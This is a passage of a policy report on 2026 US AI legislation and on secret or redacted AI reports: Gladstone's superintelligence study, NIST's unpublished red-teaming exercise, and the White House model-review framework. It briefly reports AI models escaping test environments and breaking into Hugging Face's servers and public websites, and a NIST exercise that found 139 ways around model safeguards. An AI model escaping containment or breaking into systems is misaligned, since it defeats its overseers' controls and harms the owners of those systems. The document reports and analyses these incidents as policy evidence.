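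The draft quickly met opposition. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), issued the same day, said that the proposal "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Despite its name, the commission is a group of House Democrats that Jeffries set up and Lieu helps lead. Lieu and Obernolte had signed a unanimous-sounding report together eighteen months before the commission rejected Obernolte's draft.

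Obernolte and Trahan then took out the part about the most advanced models, revised it and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would have to publish information about their models, manage risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The requirements would depend on the developer's size. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license the auditors, as *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains. Gladstone had wanted the government to license the developers.

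The sponsors' announcement does not name any commissioned report, but the California experts' report may have influenced the bill indirectly. Trahan's summary lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": access to or theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test. California's SB 53 lists the same four kinds in some of the same words, but Trahan's summary does not mention SB 53's condition that a theft or a loss of control must cause death or injury. The federal bill also includes the independent audits that were dropped from SB 53. On both points, the federal bill is closer to the experts' report than SB 53 is.

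The other main bills have weaker links to official advice. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September by pointing to AI agents that had broken into public websites. Their argument did not depend on a commission's advice. The table covers the proposals with the most support or publicity.

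| Proposal | What it would do | Link to an official report |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act (April 2026) | Voluntary standards, research, training and penalties for fraud | Explicitly based on the House task force's report |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | A general federal framework that overrides some state laws | A supporter credits the House task force |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Audits, risk frameworks and incident reports for large developers | None named; overlaps with California's law and its experts' report |
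| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | A federal program to test and monitor advanced AI | None apparent |
| Lieu–Moran bill | A "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down | None apparent |
| Sanders bill (September 2026) | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a federal AI department | None apparent |

The last row comes from Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The proposed department resembles the agency in Gladstone's plan, although many people had suggested such an agency before Gladstone. None of these proposals openly relies on a commissioned report, unless the House task force's report, which legislators wrote, counts as outside advice.

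LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act before a six-week recess, although CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some Democrats had asked him to delay the recess until members passed safeguards. Unless Congress acts in the next four weeks, all of these bills will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

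### Another commission?

Zoë Baird argued for a new commission on 23 October. She had advised Biden's commerce secretary and, before that, led the Markle Foundation, which funds work on technology policy. She wanted the commission's members to be drawn from committee leaders, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions: what the federal government should be able to do, what developers and users of AI should be responsible for, how companies and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

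Baird hopes that a commission could build agreement quickly in an area where Congress and the president are far apart. Its members would have time to learn from one another, and her list of members includes the legislators who would later have to pass its proposals. Including them is sensible, because the Cyberspace Solarium Commission owed much of its success to the serving members of Congress who sat on it.

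Baird's precedents are less encouraging than she suggests. The commission that proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism after the Cold War reported in 1996, more than six years after the Berlin Wall fell. Amy Zegart found that most such reviews before 2001 had little effect. Baird's example of speed is a private task force on information sharing, convened by her own foundation, which began in April 2002 and produced a blueprint in six months. The official 9/11 Commission absorbed its ideas over the next 20 months.

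The timetable would be difficult too. Baird wants Congress to be ready to regulate by the spring of 2027. The 2018 AI commission first met seven months after the president signed the law that created it. If Congress passed a law in late January 2027 and appointments took as long, the new commission would first meet in August. A report six months later would arrive in February 2028, during the presidential primary season.

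The president would normally have to sign that law. In September, Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Solender. Congress might avoid his objections by putting the commission in the annual defense bill, as it did in 2018. It could instead use a committee of its own members, which does not need the president's signature.

Several Democrats have asked for a select committee on AI. Ruben Gallego wrote to Senate leaders after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján made a similar proposal in late September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Lieu privately suggested a House version to his party's leaders. After Democrats won both chambers in November, the idea became part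 of a contest to lead the Senate. John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that "the U.S. Senate is acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day and also suggested a select committee.

Giella reports that Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint House-Senate committee and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment. That office employed its own experts to advise Congress from the early 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped its funding. Congress never repealed the law behind it, so reviving it would mainly require funding. A permanent office would avoid the slow start that hampers commissions, and it would still exist when new models made its last report obsolete. Schumer's spokesperson said he had been working with incoming committee chairs for months so that they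 could "hit the ground running" in January.

The history of the House task force gives some support to both sides of the argument about commissions. Its members agreed on a long text, and its two leaders turned some of it into a bill. But their agreement on general principles did not extend to the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate particular companies and override particular state laws. The act's six original sponsors included only two task force members, the Republicans Obernolte and Franklin, and none of the task force's 12 Democrats.

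Publishing a draft bill seems to have worked better. Only seven weeks passed between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, less time than a commission would have needed to appoint its staff. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, describes this as fast for Congress on any subject. In that time, critics told the sponsors what they disliked, and the sponsors changed it. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI, had been worried by the first version but called the second the strongest AI safety proposal to date. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Purser praised its audits and its narrower effect on state laws.

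However, speed did not get the bill a vote, and more advice would not have either, because House leaders and the president opposed strict rules. A commission might persuade a few undecided legislators, or give them a respectable reason to support what they had resisted, as the California report did for Gavin Newsom. But it could just as easily give them a reason to wait until 2028.

Much depends on which questions Congress leaves to the commission. Baird herself wants some steps "right away", including independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews, and Van Hollen wants enforceable rules now and a long-term framework later. Congress already has detailed text on audits and incident reports, so another study of them would mostly cause delay. It has much less on what to offer China in a treaty or what powers a permanent regulator should have. Those are better subjects for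 a commission, provided its supporters reintroduce the bills in January without waiting for its report.

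## Redacted, classified and unpublished reports, 2025 to 2026

The task forces and commissions that advised Congress published most of what they recommended. But officials sometimes get a fuller text than the public does, and sometimes the public gets nothing. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, which had written the State Department's 2024 report, published a new study after removing some of the text. By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had shelved a finished report on an AI testing exercise. In September 2026 an advocacy group sued for the rules under which the White House reviews new AI models. Those rules are government policy, not a commissioned report, but the lawsuit made officials explain the secrecy in writing, which neither Gladstone nor NIST has had to do.

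### Gladstone's second report

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, asked what the United States would need if it decided to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) as a national project. The brothers spent 12 months on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, staff at AI labs, constitutional lawyers and executives of companies that build data centres. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators to assess their security.

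They concluded that private labs could not protect what they were building. China might steal the models, or use Chinese-made parts to spy on the data centres or disable them. Perhaps nobody could control a superintelligence, and anyone who could would hold too much power. The brothers took no position on whether the project should go ahead, as Perrigo pointed out in TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Nathan Labenz, who interviewed them for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, expected some people to treat the study as a blueprint for winning a race with China. He took it as a warning not to try, because the government would have so many weaknesses to fix and would concentrate so much power in fixing them.

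The public copy runs to 62 pages. A note on the first page warns that the authors randomized the length of the redacted text. This is a sensible precaution, since a reader can sometimes guess a short name from the width of a gap. It also means that nobody outside can tell whether a gap stands for a word or a page. The missing material falls into four categories:

- details of possible attacks on data centres and labs
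- information that could identify sources
- the names of some companies
- parts of the proposed strategy towards rival countries.

The brothers told Perrigo that the unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House in the weeks before publication. The White House did not respond to his request for comment, so the brothers are the only source for this, and there is no evidence of who read the document or what they thought of it.

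Nothing public suggests that the full version is classified. The company seems to have chosen the cuts itself. Readers therefore have fewer rights than they would against an agency, because a private company does not have to cite a legal exemption for each cut, and nobody can use FOIA to make it justify one.

### Who paid for it

Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China* called the study "government-sponsored". The article is a rewrite of Perrigo's, which said only that Gladstone consults for the government. The study's title page gives the brothers' names and a company email address. The title page, summary and introduction don't mention a sponsor, and the title page has no disclaimer like the State Department disclaimer on the 2024 report.

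There is therefore no public evidence that the government ordered or paid for this study, which appears to be a private sequel to the earlier, commissioned report. Raw Story may have confused the two. Gladstone gets most of its revenue from government, so public contracts may have helped support the company while the brothers were writing the study, as with anything else they wrote.

Prince William County, Virginia, has a copy on its website, which could add to the confusion because a government address makes a document look official. The file name links the copy to a county group that advises on rules for data centres. The group met the month after Gladstone published, and the notes, Prince William County's *Data Center Ordinance Advisory Group Teams meeting* (2025), cover noise at night, a survey of residents and the difficulty of taking data centre owners to court, but do not mention Gladstone.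 Someone probably shared the study with the group as background reading, and there is no sign that the county paid for it or endorsed it.

### What a reader of the public copy can check

A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal the company's models. Someone had reported one of them on an internal message channel, but the researcher said it went unaddressed for months. The version Perrigo saw did not explain either weakness. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" but that they appeared outdated. The spokesperson also said that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security programme.

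This is a weak answer, because OpenAI can't be confident that a claim is out of date without knowing what it refers to. But the redactions also made a better answer difficult, since OpenAI could not show that it had fixed a flaw the report did not identify. Readers cannot tell who is right.

Greg Allen, who had predicted that the government would not adopt the 2024 report's limits on training, was more sympathetic this time. He told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already broken into the chipmaker Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. This is a good argument that AI companies are vulnerable, and it needs no secret evidence, but it does not confirm any of the particular attacks in the study.

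The most striking of these attacks would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The brothers were right to leave out the method, but without it an outsider cannot tell whether the figures come from a test, an engineer's estimate or a guess.

Harris and Harris write in their study that, according to lab insiders, foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. In a footnote, they say that later reports justified the insiders' concerns, and give examples: Chinese hackers had sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer had taken trade secrets, and hackers had obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' data. These cases show that spies are interested in AI companies, but none of them is a theft of a leading model's weights.

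Another weakness is visible because the paper still includes its reasoning. It predicts that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously", and says this will be a sign that China is diverting the equipment to its own data centres. But companies were already waiting years for many of these parts because so many data centres were being built at once, so waits could easily get longer even if China diverted nothing.

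Some of the study has held up well. The brothers warned that AI models might themselves attack the computers they run on, and described an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test environment to finish a task. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers. This is a reason to take the brothers seriously, although it doesn't show whether the redacted passages are accurate.

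### The testing report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, testing AI systems for weaknesses. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by people involved in the project, 457 people enrolled in an online qualifying round, and the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers. Four companies volunteered their systems, which included Meta's Llama model and software that generates video avatars. The testers also had to judge whether NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for this kind of work.

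WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the results. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's findings, the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They got some systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. They also found some categories in NIST's guide too vague to use. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report existed and had not been published. The participant noted that it was January 2025 at the time and told readers to "draw your own conclusions".

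Several people told WIRED that NIST withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials could have done so without an order from that administration, by guessing what their new superiors would dislike. One participant suspected political hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI's role in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

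These accounts come from unnamed people and are not entirely consistent. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release such studies even under Joe Biden, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation.

The new administration could have used the results. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of testing and for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The testers had just tried NIST's categories on real products, so officials could have learned from their report which ones worked in practice, even if the categories the White House disliked were removed.

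NIST has not publicly cited security as a reason for holding the report back, although a list of 139 methods could help people misuse the systems. It could have removed the methods and published the rest, including the criticism of its own guide. Company representatives attended the exercise, so NIST could also have warned them about the flaws before publishing.

A year later, the organisers were oddly cautious about naming their government partner. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the Arlington exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and then thank their colleagues at NIST at the end of the paper. But they describe quite openly how the exercise worked, which makes it hard to believe that security required NIST to withhold every page.

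### The lawsuit over the White House framework

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI. It gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating company gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a powerful new model. Selected "trusted partners" can then use the model early. The order classifies the process for deciding which models are covered, but does not classify the framework.

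The government soon used a stronger power, export controls. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a directive the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June led the company to suspend access to two models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws.

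The White House finished its AI model evaluation framework by the start of August and went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It had no plans to release the framework to the public, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. An unnamed official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller AI labs were unhappy. They could not prepare for a review whose rules only their larger competitors had read.

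Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed FOIA requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE and the legal authority for both programmes, but not the classified thresholds. It also asked the court to act quickly because companies release new models every few weeks or months and Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on.

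The information also matters to people outside the companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner considers the new arrangement a licensing system in practice. Gladstone proposed in 2024 that Congress license AI developers by law. If Conner is right, the executive branch has acquired some of that power without a law or published rules.

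The White House science office responded in mid-September with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all of the text was redacted and that the pages disclosed little except the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request under an agreement with the government. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government still refused on 30 October to release the key documents.

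The government sent its refusal with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for keeping it secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the index's contents.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
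| A draft of an executive order, which the government cites on the question of legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |
| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | None listed | None given |

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. This lawsuit has so far produced mostly redactions and an index, while the one over the 2018 AI commission's closed meetings eventually produced thousands of pages.

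The index at least commits the government to specific grounds that a judge can test. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. There could be an innocent explanation. The official may have been mistaken, the framework may quote some of the classified thresholds, or senior officials may have classified it later, which American rules allow even after someone has requested a document. But each explanation would justify withholding a different amount. If the framework quotes classified thresholds, for example, the government could remove them and release the rest.

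The government's claim of privilege over the framework is also doubtful. The privilege for internal deliberation is meant to protect advice that officials give before a decision, but the government had finished the framework and discussed it with companies. It has also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which may be harder to overcome.

The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says the names come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence, and hackers would like to know which organisations have early access to a powerful model. But the public would need the names to find out whether the government had favoured its friends, one of the possibilities that Protect Democracy raises.

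### Security, sources or politics

People may withhold a document to prevent an attack, protect someone who talked to them, or avoid political trouble. They can have all of these motives at once, so a sound security reason does not rule out a political one. The reason they give is weak evidence of their motives by itself, but what they withhold, and from whom, is better evidence.

Someone redacting a report for security reasons would normally remove only the method of an attack and leave the conclusion, keep the removed material from everyone who did not need it, and release it once the danger had passed. Gladstone's treatment of attack details fits this pattern fairly well. The White House's treatment of the framework fits less well, because officials went over it with a group of companies and then withheld all seven pages from the public. Records showing when the framework was classified,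 and whether the companies had to sign secrecy agreements, would help to settle whether security was the reason.

An author can hide a source's identity and usually still say how many people made a claim, what jobs they had and whether they saw the events themselves. Harris and Harris often give a source's former job, and they print one former OpenAI researcher's admission that he was guessing about the company's motives. Their reasons for hiding company names are less clear. They quote a former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit saying that legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab might be, but they redact the lab's name. The name might reveal the source if few officials had dealt with that lab. Redacting it also spares the lab embarrassment and protects Harris and Harris's access to it. If the source had no objection to naming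 the lab, protecting the source would not explain the redaction.

Political motives are the hardest to establish because officials seldom write them down. The NIST report was awaiting release when the presidency changed hands, which is suspicious, but an agency that had always been slow to publish might not have published it by then anyway. Emails about the decision would be better evidence, as would proof that NIST published similar reports with more welcome findings. It would also help to know whether anyone at NIST raised a security objection at the time or suggested publishing a shorter version.

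Anyone could request those emails from NIST under FOIA, though the agency could redact many of them as internal deliberation. A judge in a FOIA case can read the withheld records in private, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could interview the staff. Gladstone's redactions are harder to investigate, and probably only a congressional committee could make the company explain them.

### Frank advice that outsiders cannot check

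The strongest argument for a restricted version is that it can be specific. An official can act on a known flaw at a named lab, but can do little about a general warning that security is poor. If Gladstone had written a single version for everyone, it would presumably have left out the attack details, and the White House would have learned less.

This assumes that the officials who receive the full version can judge it. A White House adviser is unlikely to know whether a $20,000 attack would work. The people most likely to spot a mistake, such as the engineers who run the data centre or OpenAI's security staff, may never see a passage that was withheld to keep it from China. Secrecy can also make a claim seem stronger, because readers may assume that the proof is in the part they can't see.

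The objection is most serious when authors hide strategy. Harris and Harris want any national project to work closely with operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries, and they redact part of their description of the capabilities the United States should develop. Such operations could start a conflict. Publishing a way to damage a data centre would mainly help attackers, but voters and legislators need to know what kind of confrontation Harris and Harris are recommending to judge whether it is worth the risk.

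Authors can have secret evidence checked without publishing it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the AI agents had done, and published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, roughly six weeks after the incident. Protect Democracy cites this as an example for the government to follow. OpenAI chose the investigators, so the arrangement was not fully independent, but readers could compare the company's account with a second one.

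Gladstone could do something similar by asking engineers with no stake in its conclusions to read the attack passages and say publicly whether they agree. Officials could ask for the same review before relying on the full version. Until then, the reported $20,000 attack is reason enough for the government to inspect a data centre, but the public evidence is too weak to justify rebuilding one.
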